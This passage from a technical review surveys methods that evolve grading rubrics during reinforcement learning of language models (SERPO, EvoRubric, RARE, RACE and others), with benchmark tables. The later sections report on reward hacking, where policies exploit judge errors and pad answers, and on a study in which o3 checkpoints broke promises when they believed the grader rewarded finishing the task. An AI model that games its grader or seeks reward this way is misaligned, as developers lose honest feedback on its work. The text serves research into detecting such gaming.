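| Judge also trained | 43.22 | 53.65 | 62.21 |
| Criteria writer also trained | 43.82 | 53.80 | 62.96 |
| Full SERPO | 49.83 | 54.73 | 62.50 |

Updating the criteria added 6.3 points on HealthBench. Such a large gain would be unlikely if most pools had locked in harmful criteria. Answers grew to 1.38 times the base model's length with full SERPO, compared with 2.29 times with fixed criteria. A separate run on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, raised the score from 57.29 to 77.60. On four tests that SERPO did not train on, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 6.1 points.

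The benefit of updating the criteria is less clear outside the training questions. On LLMEval-Med, the version with fixed criteria scored about a point higher than full SERPO. The scores are averages over repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

Training the judge along with the policy lowered the HealthBench score by 6.6 points, and training the writer with the policy lowered it by 6.0. One likely reason is that a judge that changes during training doesn't apply a consistent standard. Freezing the judge avoids that problem but preserves any blind spots it started with.

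### EvoRubric: four lists that have to agree

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, train one model both to answer questions and to write criteria, with a separate reward for each task. Every question has a permanent list of two to eight criteria, which the original model wrote before training, and a memory for up to ten more. At each visit, the model writes eight responses, reads them, and writes four separate lists of new criteria. The lists then go through three checks:

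1. The meta-verifier, a frozen copy of the original model, rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to measure, trivial or redundant, or that make unjustified demands about length or style.
2. A larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks the responses on the remaining criteria. EvoRubric excludes a list if it gives every response the same total score.
3. EvoRubric calculates the correlation between each list's scores and the average scores of the other lists. This leave-one-out agreement must be above 0.2.

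All lists that pass count towards the current reward, but only the list with the highest agreement adds its criteria to the memory. At later visits, a stored criterion doesn't count if every response gets the same mark on it. EvoRubric deletes the criterion if all the responses behave as desired, but keeps it if they all fail. RLER would delete it in both cases.

Sheng and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.2, but they measured correlation with correct answers, whereas EvoRubric measures correlation with other lists by the same model. Suppose three lists give the headache responses X, Y and Z average scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, while a fourth gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 because it rewards urgent advice. The fourth list's correlation with the others is −0.96, so EvoRubric excludes it. Agreement is also part of the reward for writing criteria, so the model learns to write lists that resemble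 its other lists.

This favours the model's most common opinion rather than its oldest criteria. A wrong opinion can still persist if most lists keep repeating it.

### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between four lists would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r:

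equivalent number of independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges trained from the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.36–0.39, so four of them would be equivalent to about two independent ones. The study measured judges rather than lists of criteria, but four lists from one model could easily be as strongly correlated. GPT-OSS-120B also scores the responses for all four lists, so if it favours confident answers on every criterion, the lists will agree for that reason alone.

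Adding more votes from the same model doesn't solve this problem. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, rewarded a model for matching its own majority answer. Using 16 answers per question instead of 4 improved the result on one test and worsened it on three. On PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects a user's preferences, the loss grew from 8 points to 26.

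Using different models as writers seems more promising. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write medical criteria independently, and kept only those that all three had proposed in some form. Two experts rated 99.3% of these criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria from one model. A policy trained on the agreed criteria scored 32.71 on the hard version of HealthBench, while policies trained on one model's criteria scored at most 26.02. However, the policy trained on the agreed criteria scored only 45.29 on an instruction-following test, while the others scored over 80. A fourth model also screened the agreed criteria for errors, so agreement may not explain the whole gain on HealthBench.

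Requiring all three models to agree also removes many useful criteria. If each model has an independent 50% chance of proposing a particular criterion, at least one will propose it 87.5% of the time, but all three only 12.5% of the time. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.56 among leading models from three companies, higher than among weaker models.

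### What EvoRubric's checks contribute

Guan and colleagues removed parts of EvoRubric one at a time while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The scores are averages over three training runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the grader.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.19 | 49.25 |
| Fixed list of criteria | 38.89 | 52.95 |
| No reward for separating responses | 38.92 | 51.11 |
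| No peer agreement | 40.80 | 50.16 |
| No training in writing criteria | 41.58 | 49.93 |
| No memory | 42.26 | 52.41 |
| No meta-verifier | 43.13 | 47.81 |
| Full EvoRubric | 45.13 | 53.75 |

Peer agreement can exclude a correct minority view, but removing it lowered the scores by 4.3 and 3.6 points. On LLMEval-Med, however, full EvoRubric beat the fixed list by only 0.8 points, and every reduced version did worse than the fixed list.

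Peer agreement alone did not keep out bad criteria, and Guan and colleagues write that "consensus itself does not establish correctness". Three annotators checked the memories for 20 medical questions after each of the four passes through the training data. Without the meta-verifier, the share of invalid criteria rose from 12.1% after the first pass to 39.1% after the fourth, compared with a rise from 1.1% to 5.1% with it.

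The memories also became more repetitive. After the first pass, 165 of the 185 stored criteria were valid and covered something new, while another 18 (about 10%) were valid but repeated a stored or permanent criterion. After the fourth pass, 31 of 157 (about 20%) were valid but repetitive. The meta-verifier compares new criteria with the permanent list, but the check against the memory removes only word-for-word copies.

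When the memory is full, EvoRubric evicts the oldest criteria. This prevents early criteria from becoming locked in but ignores how useful they are. Turnover may be very fast. After training had visited each question once, the audited memories already held an average of 9.25 criteria, so a single list had nearly filled them. A second list of the same length would push out almost all of the first. A check for invented sources could disappear at the second or third visit while the policy still invents sources. EvoRubric doesn't store evicted criteria, so the check returns only if the model writes it again, as with final retirement in RuHarness.

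As in RLER, any mistakes in the permanent list stay there, but one experiment suggests the list's influence is limited. When the criteria were fixed, training with a list written by human experts scored 2.9 points higher on HealthBench than training with a list written by the model. When EvoRubric started from these lists, the difference disappeared: the experts' list led to a score of 44.64 and the model's to 45.13. Criteria added later apparently made up for the weaker start. But the model's list was probably incomplete rather than wrong, and adding missing criteria is easier than overcoming mistaken ones.

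### How to test for lock-in

Benchmark gains and ablations don't measure lock-in directly, because neither shows what happens to a correct criterion when the pool's ranking is wrong. Average accuracy can also rise while a model gets worse on many questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) showed this for mathematics problems, where training rewarded the majority answer but the researchers knew the correct one. Across three models and two tests, the models got worse on 21.6% of problems and newly learned to solve only 0.7%. One model got worse on more than half the problems in a test, but its average accuracy stayed level or rose slightly because it became more reliable on problems it could already solve.

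The problems that got worse rarely recovered. Often the correct answer had won the vote early on, then permanently lost its majority. The damage depended heavily on the model. On the same test, only 0.8% of problems got worse for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them. The study also suggests that the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, could serve as an early warning, because it fell before accuracy did.

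Ong and colleagues come closer to measuring lock-in for criteria. They counted how often another reward preferred the correct answer when a model's consensus favoured a wrong one. The fixed criteria of *Rubrics as Rewards* did so in 48% of cases on a humour test and 41% on a sentiment test, and RLER did so in 49% and 37%. A method that compared two answers by looking for evidence in the original video reached 56% and 51%. The comparison didn't include SERPO or EvoRubric, or follow individual criteria over time.

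A direct test would introduce a known error and measure whether the system corrects it. Physicians could rank a fixed set of responses to each of 50 medical questions. Researchers would then run SERPO twice on these questions, once with starting criteria that match the physicians' ranking and once with criteria that reverse it. After several visits, they would add the same physician-written criterion to both pools for each question, and record:

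- whether the new criterion is still in the pool ten visits later, and with what weight
- how closely the pool's ranking of the fixed responses matches the physicians' ranking
- how often the pool's ranking changes between visits
- whether the policy's answer to each question gets better or worse, as judged by physicians

If lock-in occurs, the new criterion should survive less often in the run that started with the reversed ranking, and the pool's ranking should stop changing while it is still wrong. A third run could start with the same reversed criteria but calculate agreement from the physicians' ranking. If the new criterion survived there, SERPO's reliance on its own ranking would be the likely cause of the criterion's loss in the earlier reversed run.

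## RARE and RACE: replacing spent criteria or rewriting the list

SERPO and EvoRubric store new criteria until the pool is full and then evict some. RARE and RACE, which both appeared in October 2026, don't accumulate a pool. RARE gives each prompt a fixed-length list and replaces a criterion only once every response fully meets it. RACE stores no criteria and instead trains a model to write a new list each time a prompt comes up.

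### Which criteria RARE may replace

In RARE, each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, and the reward is the points a response earns divided by the points available. The policy writes eight responses at each visit to a prompt. A criterion becomes eligible for replacement if all eight earn full points on it. Suppose that a list has four criteria worth 2 points each:

| Criterion | Points earned by responses 1 to 8 | Eligible? |
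|---|---|---|
| "Cites a source for each claim" | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yes |
| "States how certain the evidence is" | 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 2 | No |
| "Answers in the first paragraph" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | No |
| "Mentions side effects" | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 | No |

Tian and colleagues keep the criterion about the first paragraph because the policy may still learn to meet it. They also keep "Mentions side effects", although only one response lost a point on it. RLER could delete a criterion like this to make room for one with a larger score spread.

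A language model then reads the eight responses and writes a criterion for a difference between them that the rest of the list misses, such as "makes no claim that its own source contradicts". The judge scores the same eight responses on it, so the new criterion counts in the current update. If response 3 scores zero on it, that response's reward falls from 5/8 to 3/8. The new criterion is worth as many points as the old one, so the other criteria keep their share of the reward. RARE replaces at most three criteria each time a prompt comes up and uses the revised list the next time.

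Since saturated criteria cancel out under GRPO, losing the old criterion matters only at later visits, when it might have separated the responses again.

This rule protects bad criteria as well as useful ones. RARE can't drop "uses at least three headings" until the policy has learned to use three headings in every response. A criterion that no response can meet stays for the whole run and takes up one of the list's few places. A meaningless criterion is also nearly permanent, because if the judge in effect awards full points by coin toss, all eight responses get them only once in 256 visits on average.

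### The script-writing experiment

Tian and colleagues tested RARE on writing scripts for short videos. They had one model reconstruct scripts from 930 existing videos and another write several creative requests for each, which gave 5,989 request-script pairs. They trained Qwen3-4B on 5,393 of the requests and tested it on the other 596. GPT-5.4 wrote three to eight starting criteria per request and all the replacement criteria. It also scored the final scripts on twelve fixed measures, such as whether the plot makes sense.

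The experiment compared three kinds of replacement. Negative criteria give full points if a flaw seen in some of the scripts is absent, positive criteria give full points if a desired quality is present, and the mixed version allows both. A further version of RARE periodically revises one list shared by all requests for the same type of video. The scores are out of 100 and average four training runs:

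| Criteria | One list per request | One shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 71.98 | 72.81 |
| RARE, negative replacements | 75.80 | – |
| RARE, mixed replacements | 74.63 | – |
| RARE, positive replacements | 73.96 | – |
| RARE, shared list | – | 73.89 |
| RLER, adapted | 70.37 | – |
| MPO, adapted | – | 71.61 |

Negative replacements probably did best because they kept distinguishing between scripts for longer. They restored differences between scripts in 78.2% of updates, compared with 67.5% for positive ones. When a negative criterion came up again in the second pass through the data, all eight scripts fully met it in 24.5% of cases, compared with 34.1% for positive criteria.

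In one case, all eight scripts covered everything the request asked for, so RARE replaced the coverage criterion with one about whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script then got no points because its ghost turned out to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and scored the test, so its scores may have been biased towards the kind of script it tends to rate highly. Tian and colleagues therefore asked five doctoral students to compare 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. Most raters preferred the script from the model trained with negative replacements in 38 pairs, and the one from the model trained with fixed criteria in 13. This is good evidence that the improvement is real, at least for scripts. On two other writing and general tasks, with one run each, scores rose only slightly,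 from 8.26 to 8.34 out of 10 and from 4.15 to 4.26 out of 5.

In a more controlled test of the shared lists, Tian and colleagues trained two copies of the same checkpoint for 20 steps at the first revision for each type of video, one with the old list and one with the new. The copy trained with the new list led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. Everything else was the same, so the revised list must have caused the difference.

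### Why pool selection lost to fixed lists

The two adapted methods, RLER and Meta Policy Optimization (MPO), did worse overall than fixed lists of criteria. The adapted RLER kept DR Tulu's permanent criteria and five-place buffer. MPO, a 2025 method, analyses scored outputs and merges its refinements into a shared list. RLER trailed the fixed lists by 3.3 points on 2D animation but beat them by 0.3 on 3D and stop-motion. Most of MPO's shortfall was also on 2D animation.

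Tian and colleagues argue that selecting from a pool can remove useful feedback. In RLER, this can apply only to the added criteria, because RLER never removed the starting ones. The added criteria may also have outweighed the starting ones, since a request could have ten added criteria by its second visit and only three to eight starting ones. RARE changed its criteria much less. Only about 31% of visits led to a replacement, and those visits replaced an average of 1.6 criteria.

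The experiment also gave RLER's buffer little chance to work. Training lasted for only two passes through the data, so the buffer could carry criteria over just once for each prompt. In DR Tulu's full run, each prompt came up about 15 times, and the agent's searches kept giving the criteria writer new facts to check, whereas the script writer didn't search.

Tian and colleagues had less reason to tune the rival methods they adapted than to tune their own, and they report only one configuration of each rival method. The human raters also did not rate scripts from RLER or MPO, so GPT-5.4's scores are the only evidence for that part of the ranking. The results show that pool selection can do harm in a short run, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform in a long one.

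They also don't isolate the effect of RARE's rule of replacing only saturated criteria. The researchers could have tested this by replacing the same number of randomly chosen criteria, with the same writer and the same rescoring. Without that test, we can't tell whether the gain comes from the rule or from well-written criteria about flaws.

### Whether later scripts still met the replaced criteria

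Replacing a criterion is harmless if the policy keeps meeting it. To check whether it does, Tian and colleagues took 940 updates from the first pass of the runs with negative replacements, sampled eight new scripts for each request at two later points, and scored them on the old and new criteria.

| Result for the new scripts | End of first pass | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that fully met the replaced criteria | 86.6% | 90.4% |
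| Groups where at least one script did not | 44.0% | 33.7% |
| Groups where at least one script fell short on the new criteria | 53.4% | 43.4% |

The first row supports the conclusion that the policy largely kept what it had learned. The other two rows are less favourable to replacement, because many of the replaced criteria weren't really spent. At the end of training, the old criteria would still have found a shortcoming in about a third of the groups, only ten percentage points less often than their replacements.

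The policy hasn't necessarily forgotten them. The check covers only criteria that all eight scripts in a group had just met, so some of those groups were lucky, and a new sample would look worse even if the policy hadn't changed. Such luck is more common in smaller groups. When Tian and colleagues looked at only four of the eight scripts, criteria falsely appeared saturated in 13.2% of cases.

Luck is only part of the explanation. If each script had an independent 90.4% chance of meeting the old criteria, all eight would meet them in only 45% of groups. All eight did so in 66% of groups, so the failures were concentrated in certain requests. For those requests, the policy still missed the old requirement fairly often, and the list no longer contained it.

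Giving each request its own list may also have helped the policy keep the behavior it had learned. If RARE drops a coverage criterion for one request, similar criteria may still apply to hundreds of others. Dropping a criterion from a shared list would remove it for every request, and the check did not include shared lists.

### Training the writer: EvoLM and RACE

A system can avoid storing lists of criteria by training the model that writes them. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B both to answer prompts and to write three or four criteria for each, alternating between the two tasks every 50 steps. It paired current responses with saved responses to the same prompts from earlier in the run. A list of criteria earned a higher reward the more it led a small frozen judge, Qwen3-1.7B, to score the newer response above the older one.

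This method assumes that newer responses are better. It rewards the writer for criteria that separate new responses from old ones, whether or not the new ones have improved. If the policy has started to praise its own answers, a criterion that rewards confident self-assessment will separate new from old very well. The writer then learns to produce such criteria, and the policy learns to praise itself more.

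One outside check suggests the criteria capture some real quality. On pairs of medical answers, the judge's choices matched expert-written rubrics 58.4% of the time when it used EvoLM's criteria and 52.5% when it used GPT-4.1's. Guessing would give about 50%, so both sets of criteria are weak guides.

The policy averaged 69.3 on twelve tests when the model writing the criteria was continually updated, 68.3 when Li and colleagues trained that model first and then froze it, and 67.5 when an untrained Qwen3-8B wrote the criteria. Continuing to update the writer added at most a point, and all of that gain came from two tests, HumanEval+ and AlpacaEval.

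RACE keeps EvoLM's arrangement but changes when the writer trains and on what. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, it sorts each group of eight responses as follows:

- If the scores differ enough, the group updates the policy as usual.
- If the scores are nearly tied and the responses are very similar, RACE ignores the group.
- If the scores are nearly tied but the responses differ, RACE blames the criteria. It saves the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses as a pair for training the writer.

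When too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, RACE stops updating the policy and trains the writer until its progress levels off. For each saved pair, the model writes eight lists, and each list earns:

reward = gap under the new list / gap under the old list

The gap is the score of the response that the old list preferred minus the score of the other. RACE treats an old gap below 0.05 as 0.05 and limits the reward to between −1 and 1. For example, if the old list scored two responses 0.90 and 0.86, a new list that scores them 0.90 and 0.70 has a gap of 0.20, so it earns the maximum reward of 1. A new list that prefers the second response by 0.20 earns −1.

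The writer therefore learns to repeat the old list's ranking more decisively, even though RACE saved the pair because the old list barely distinguished the two responses. If the old ranking was wrong, a list that corrects it gets the lowest possible reward. SERPO has the same problem, but its bias is in stored responses and weights that a developer can read, whereas in RACE the bias becomes part of the model.

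### What RACE gained and how its criteria changed

On eight tests of mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, RACE averaged 73.0, compared with 71.3 for EvoLM and 70.1 for criteria from an untrained Qwen3-8B. The figures for the other methods come from earlier publications, and the eight tests exclude the two that had favoured EvoLM's continued updating. Lowering the target share of ignored or saved groups from 20% to 10% reduced RACE's average to 71.4, only 0.1 above EvoLM's. No version of RACE stored criteria, so the experiment doesn't show whether an archive would have helped.

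The criteria became more specific during training. Between steps 50 and 700, the share of criteria that were only short labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. A small judge can check "the answer is 144" more reliably than "the reasoning is sound". But the model writes these values without an answer key, so if it gets the answer wrong, the criterion rewards the same mistake.

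One prompt was to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. At step 50, the list required the correct value and an explanation of why the best shape is a square. At step 350, it also required the substitution y = 24 − x and the formula that follows from it. By step 700, the list had dropped these equations and returned to broader stages such as setting up the problem and maximizing the area. This may have been an improvement, since a solution can be correct without that substitution. But RACE keeps no record of the change or the reason for it.

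RACE did not eliminate saturation. All eight responses received the same score in 24.2% of groups around step 50 and in 22.4% around step 700, while the average spread within groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.064. In a rerun of EvoLM, the share of tied groups stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800 and then rose to 44% by step 1,000.

That rerun also shows how hard it is to compare a method with a rival's version of it. In the rerun, 11.8% of EvoLM's criteria were short labels, slightly more than RACE's 9.9%, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 0.3% for EvoLM. The two teams used different prompts and may have defined labels differently, but the two figures for EvoLM differ by much more than EvoLM and RACE do in the rerun.

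### What each system carries forward

OnlineRubrics, the method from Rezaei and colleagues, keeps the human-written criteria for each prompt but uses the criteria it adds for only one update. The only information it carries over about earlier behaviour comes from the older version of the policy that it uses for comparison. Unlike EvoLM, it lets the model that writes the criteria judge whether either response is better, instead of treating one as better from the start.

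Comparing against an older version of the policy instead of a recent one made little difference. On AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, the win rate was 46.4% with human-written criteria alone, 48.1% with criteria drawn from single responses, 54.0% when the comparison used the starting model, and 55.0% when it used the policy from the previous step. Two versions one step apart are almost identical, so the benefit probably comes from comparing two responses rather than from information about how the policy used to write.

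Sheng and colleagues' RLCER also keeps no list and relies on rewarding the model for writing criteria that predict correct answers. When the researchers removed this reward, the criteria became easier and easier for the model to satisfy. With the reward, the model's scores on the criteria fell during training while its accuracy rose, so the criteria were getting harder in a useful way.

| System | What carries over to later steps | What the system looks for in a new criterion |
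|---|---|---|
| RARE | One short list per prompt | A difference that the rest of the list misses |
| OnlineRubrics | Human-written criteria and an older policy | A difference between two responses |
| RLCER | The writer's weights | A link with correct answers |
| EvoLM | The writer's weights and older responses | A preference for newer responses |
| RACE | The writer's weights and up to 2,048 pairs of responses | A clearer version of an earlier ranking |

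RLCER is the only one of the five that tests each new criterion against an external reference. OnlineRubrics has a partial reference in its human-written criteria, but it doesn't use them to test the criteria it adds.

### Short lists without a history

These systems avoid two of the problems of a growing pool. The judge's workload stays roughly constant because the number of criteria per prompt does, and near-duplicates have little time to build up. RACE and EvoLM also keep fewer outdated criteria in use. If a criterion names last year's best treatment, the writer can replace it the next time it visits the prompt, although it may repeat the error if its weights still contain the old information. In RARE, the outdated criterion stays until every response meets it.

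RACE leaves no retired criteria to test, so a developer can't find out which checks have disappeared. If its writer often includes a criterion requiring real sources early in training but rarely does so later, the policy could start inventing sources and the reward wouldn't reveal it. A simple precaution would be to have the writer produce lists for the same 100 prompts at regular intervals and count how many include each important topic. The RACE experiment used fixed prompts this way to measure the form of the criteria, but not to check for lost topics.

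Evidence on whether a history is worth keeping is mixed. ARBOR did better when it reused criteria than when it discarded them after one group, and in *AMARIS*, updating a shared list without memory gained almost nothing. But OnlineRubrics outperformed fixed lists even though it discards everything it adds. This may be because AMARIS edits a list that has to work for every prompt, so updates made without memory can undo earlier corrections. OnlineRubrics starts again from the human-written criteria each time, so it has no earlier corrections to undo.

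RARE could keep a history of replaced criteria with very little storage, since it would only need to save their text. When a place on the list opens up, the judge could first score the current responses on the criteria that used to fill it, and the system could restore one that some responses now fail. With eight responses, this takes eight judgements per old criterion. Tian and colleagues' check suggests that this search would often succeed, because the replaced criteria revealed shortcomings in a third or more of the new groups, but nobody has yet trained a policy this way.

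## Whether a policy can satisfy a varied pool without improving

Most of the rules described so far are meant to keep a pool varied, partly on the assumption that a policy can't satisfy many different checks with one trick. Shan and Shao put this in statistical terms by treating each rubric as an estimate of what makes a response good. On this view, reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching gain in quality, is overfitting to that estimate. Averaging the reward over several rubrics should then cancel out the quirks of each.

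However, averaging can't remove the blind spots of a judge that marks every criterion. The policy can also learn to fool the judge on one criterion at a time. With ten equal criteria, each trick raises the reward by a tenth, and GRPO reinforces it. The policy doesn't have to start with a response that fools the judge on ten unrelated criteria at once, which would be very rare.

### What happened with 300,000 criteria

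Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how far policies game their criteria in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their rubrics stayed fixed during training, so they did not test a growing pool. Their criteria were still highly varied because each prompt had its own rubric. A sample of 500 prompts had about 26 criteria each, and at that rate the 12,519 medical training prompts would have more than 300,000 in total.

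The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies scored the same responses on the same criteria, but its scores never affected training. Any gap between the judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from the judge, not the criteria.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

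| Run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on more than four-fifths of the medical marks. By the end, about two-thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. Training reinforces whatever the judge credits, including its mistakes, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on responses from a policy trained against it.

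With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

### The same three mistakes on every topic

GPT-5.4 sorted all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic, but not the specific point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions barely changed between judges, between subjects or during training.

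So criteria on thousands of topics shared a few weaknesses. A policy that mentions a subject without making a precise claim about it could earn undeserved credit on many of these criteria. The study doesn't establish that the policies learned such a general habit, but varying the topics wouldn't protect against it.

It also casts doubt on merging criteria, as in ARBOR and AMARIS, because judges wrongly credit criteria with several parts more often than other kinds. Splitting a compound criterion into separate checks should help, but it requires more marks per response.

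### Correct marks, worse answers

The strong judge did not solve the problem. When the three-model panel used the rubrics to compare the final medical policy with the original model, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

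Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria in the rubrics is the cause. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that forbid something or check whether claims are true carried 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but fell slightly on the second, from 51.6% to 49.6%. They also grew longer and made more false claims. This is a correlation from one run per setting, and nobody retrained the policy with a different balance of criteria.

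A small example shows why the balance could matter. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria of the form "mentions X" and a tenth, "makes no false claims", all with weight 1. A short, accurate answer that mentions five of the nine things scores 6/10. A long answer that mentions all nine but gets two facts wrong scores 9/10. The short answer would score higher only if the accuracy criterion had a weight above 4.

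Adding more material satisfies all nine criteria, even though they could concern nine different topics and so count as diverse in a novelty archive or a grid of topics. Dropping criteria at random doesn't help much either, since a random half of this rubric would still mostly reward adding material. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly objects that remedies applied during training leave the rubric's defects in place, and it tries to repair them beforehand.

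A grid could instead sort criteria by what they do, with separate cells for "includes" and "avoids" and half the total weight for each. In the example, the accurate answer would then score 0.78 and the padded one 0.50.

The case for a changing pool is also strongest here, because many faults appear only during training. Penalties for them have to be based on the policy's observed behavior, as with DR Tulu's criteria against irrelevant code and RARE's negative replacements. Mahmoud and colleagues name targeted negative criteria as a next step but did not test them. The method depends on noticing the fault, though. A judge that accepts vague claims as precise will not enforce a criterion against vagueness, however well it is worded.

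### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

The policies in these runs may simply have picked up habits that the judge rewarded. A more capable model could instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

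When the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a well-intentioned model, because both behave identically. The researchers therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want. They took checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained the other on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership values finishing the task. Putting the same information in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test.

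Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted that, so it was not simply less honest. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also increasingly favored the coding style the grader supposedly preferred over the one users or developers preferred. This trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents instead described conflicting preferences between two other parties, the size of the effect changed comparatively little.

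The experiment compares less training with more training within one run. It can't show that variety causes reward-seeking, because it doesn't compare narrow training with varied training.

### Could variety favour reward-seeking?

There is a theoretical reason to think a policy can satisfy a varied pool without improving. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

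A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives an idea of the mechanism. In each training environment, the model reasons about its reward with probability p:

expected reward = p × (reward when it reasons this way) + (1 − p) × (reward when it does not)

If reasoning about reward earns more reward, training raises p. But the model is also getting better at the task, which can close the gap in reward before p has grown much. Suppose compute allows 1,000 updates. With one environment, the skill specific to it gets up to 1,000 updates. With 100 environments, each specific skill gets about 10, but a habit of reasoning about the grader that transfers fully between environments can still benefit from all 1,000.

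In simulations of the toy model, reward-seeking prevailed when the environments were varied enough, even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more environments this took. The result assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more reward on average than ordinary skills and carries over to new environments at least as well.

Both works study varied environments, and applying them to varied criteria is an inference that no experiment has tested. One argument for it is that a changing active set resembles a changing environment. A habit that satisfies one criterion stops earning reward when that criterion is removed, so the policy gains more from learning to predict what the judge will credit, which helps on every criterion. The shared judge strengthens the resemblance, because a trick that gets undeserved credit on one criterion may also work on the next.

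On the other hand, ordinary skills probably carry over between criteria much better than between unrelated environments. A policy that learns to check its claims will do better on criteria about sources, accuracy and certainty, so real improvement can spread as easily as reward-seeking. Variety may also make reward-seeking less effective, because if the pool covers most real faults, a policy gains more from writing a good answer than from guessing at the judge's taste. Most of the policies trained with the pools described here have between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and models of that size may rarely reason about graders.

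Variety could therefore block tricks that work only on particular criteria while favouring tricks that work across many. I expect the outcome to depend less on the number of distinct criteria than on whether the judge makes the same mistakes across them.

### Checks from outside the reward

The easiest check is to score each checkpoint on held-out criteria, which never count towards the reward. These must cover different requirements from the rewarded criteria, since a reworded copy of an active criterion isn't really held out. The criteria writer must not see them either.

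On their own, they can't settle the question, because some kinds of gaming carry over to new criteria. It takes a combination of measures to tell the possibilities apart:

| What the policy has learned | Held-out criteria, training judge | Held-out criteria, independent judge | People compare whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy the rewarded criteria only | Little change | Little change | Little change or worse |
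| To fool the training judge | Better | Little change | Little change or worse |
| To include whatever criteria usually ask for | Better | Better | Often worse |
| To write better answers | Better | Better | Better |

The outcome in the third row is a real possibility. Mahmoud and colleagues did not use HealthBench's criteria in training, and the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on them. But 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards inclusion, and the judges without rubrics preferred the original model on HealthBench too. The HealthBench gains of SERPO and EvoRubric are therefore good evidence against the first row but weaker evidence against the third.

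*Rubric Dropout* describes a practical way to fill in the middle columns. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers track the share of criteria that the training judge passes and the stronger judge rejects. They also track the ordinary training reward, because a remedy that seems to reduce gaming may only be slowing learning.

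Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that does not require a second judge. They gave the policy the rubric while it wrote answers, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrank as the policy absorbed the rubric, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's reward had begun to fall. But the gap also kept shrinking in the strong-judge runs, where answers got worse by the judges' overall preference, so it does not detect a faulty rubric.

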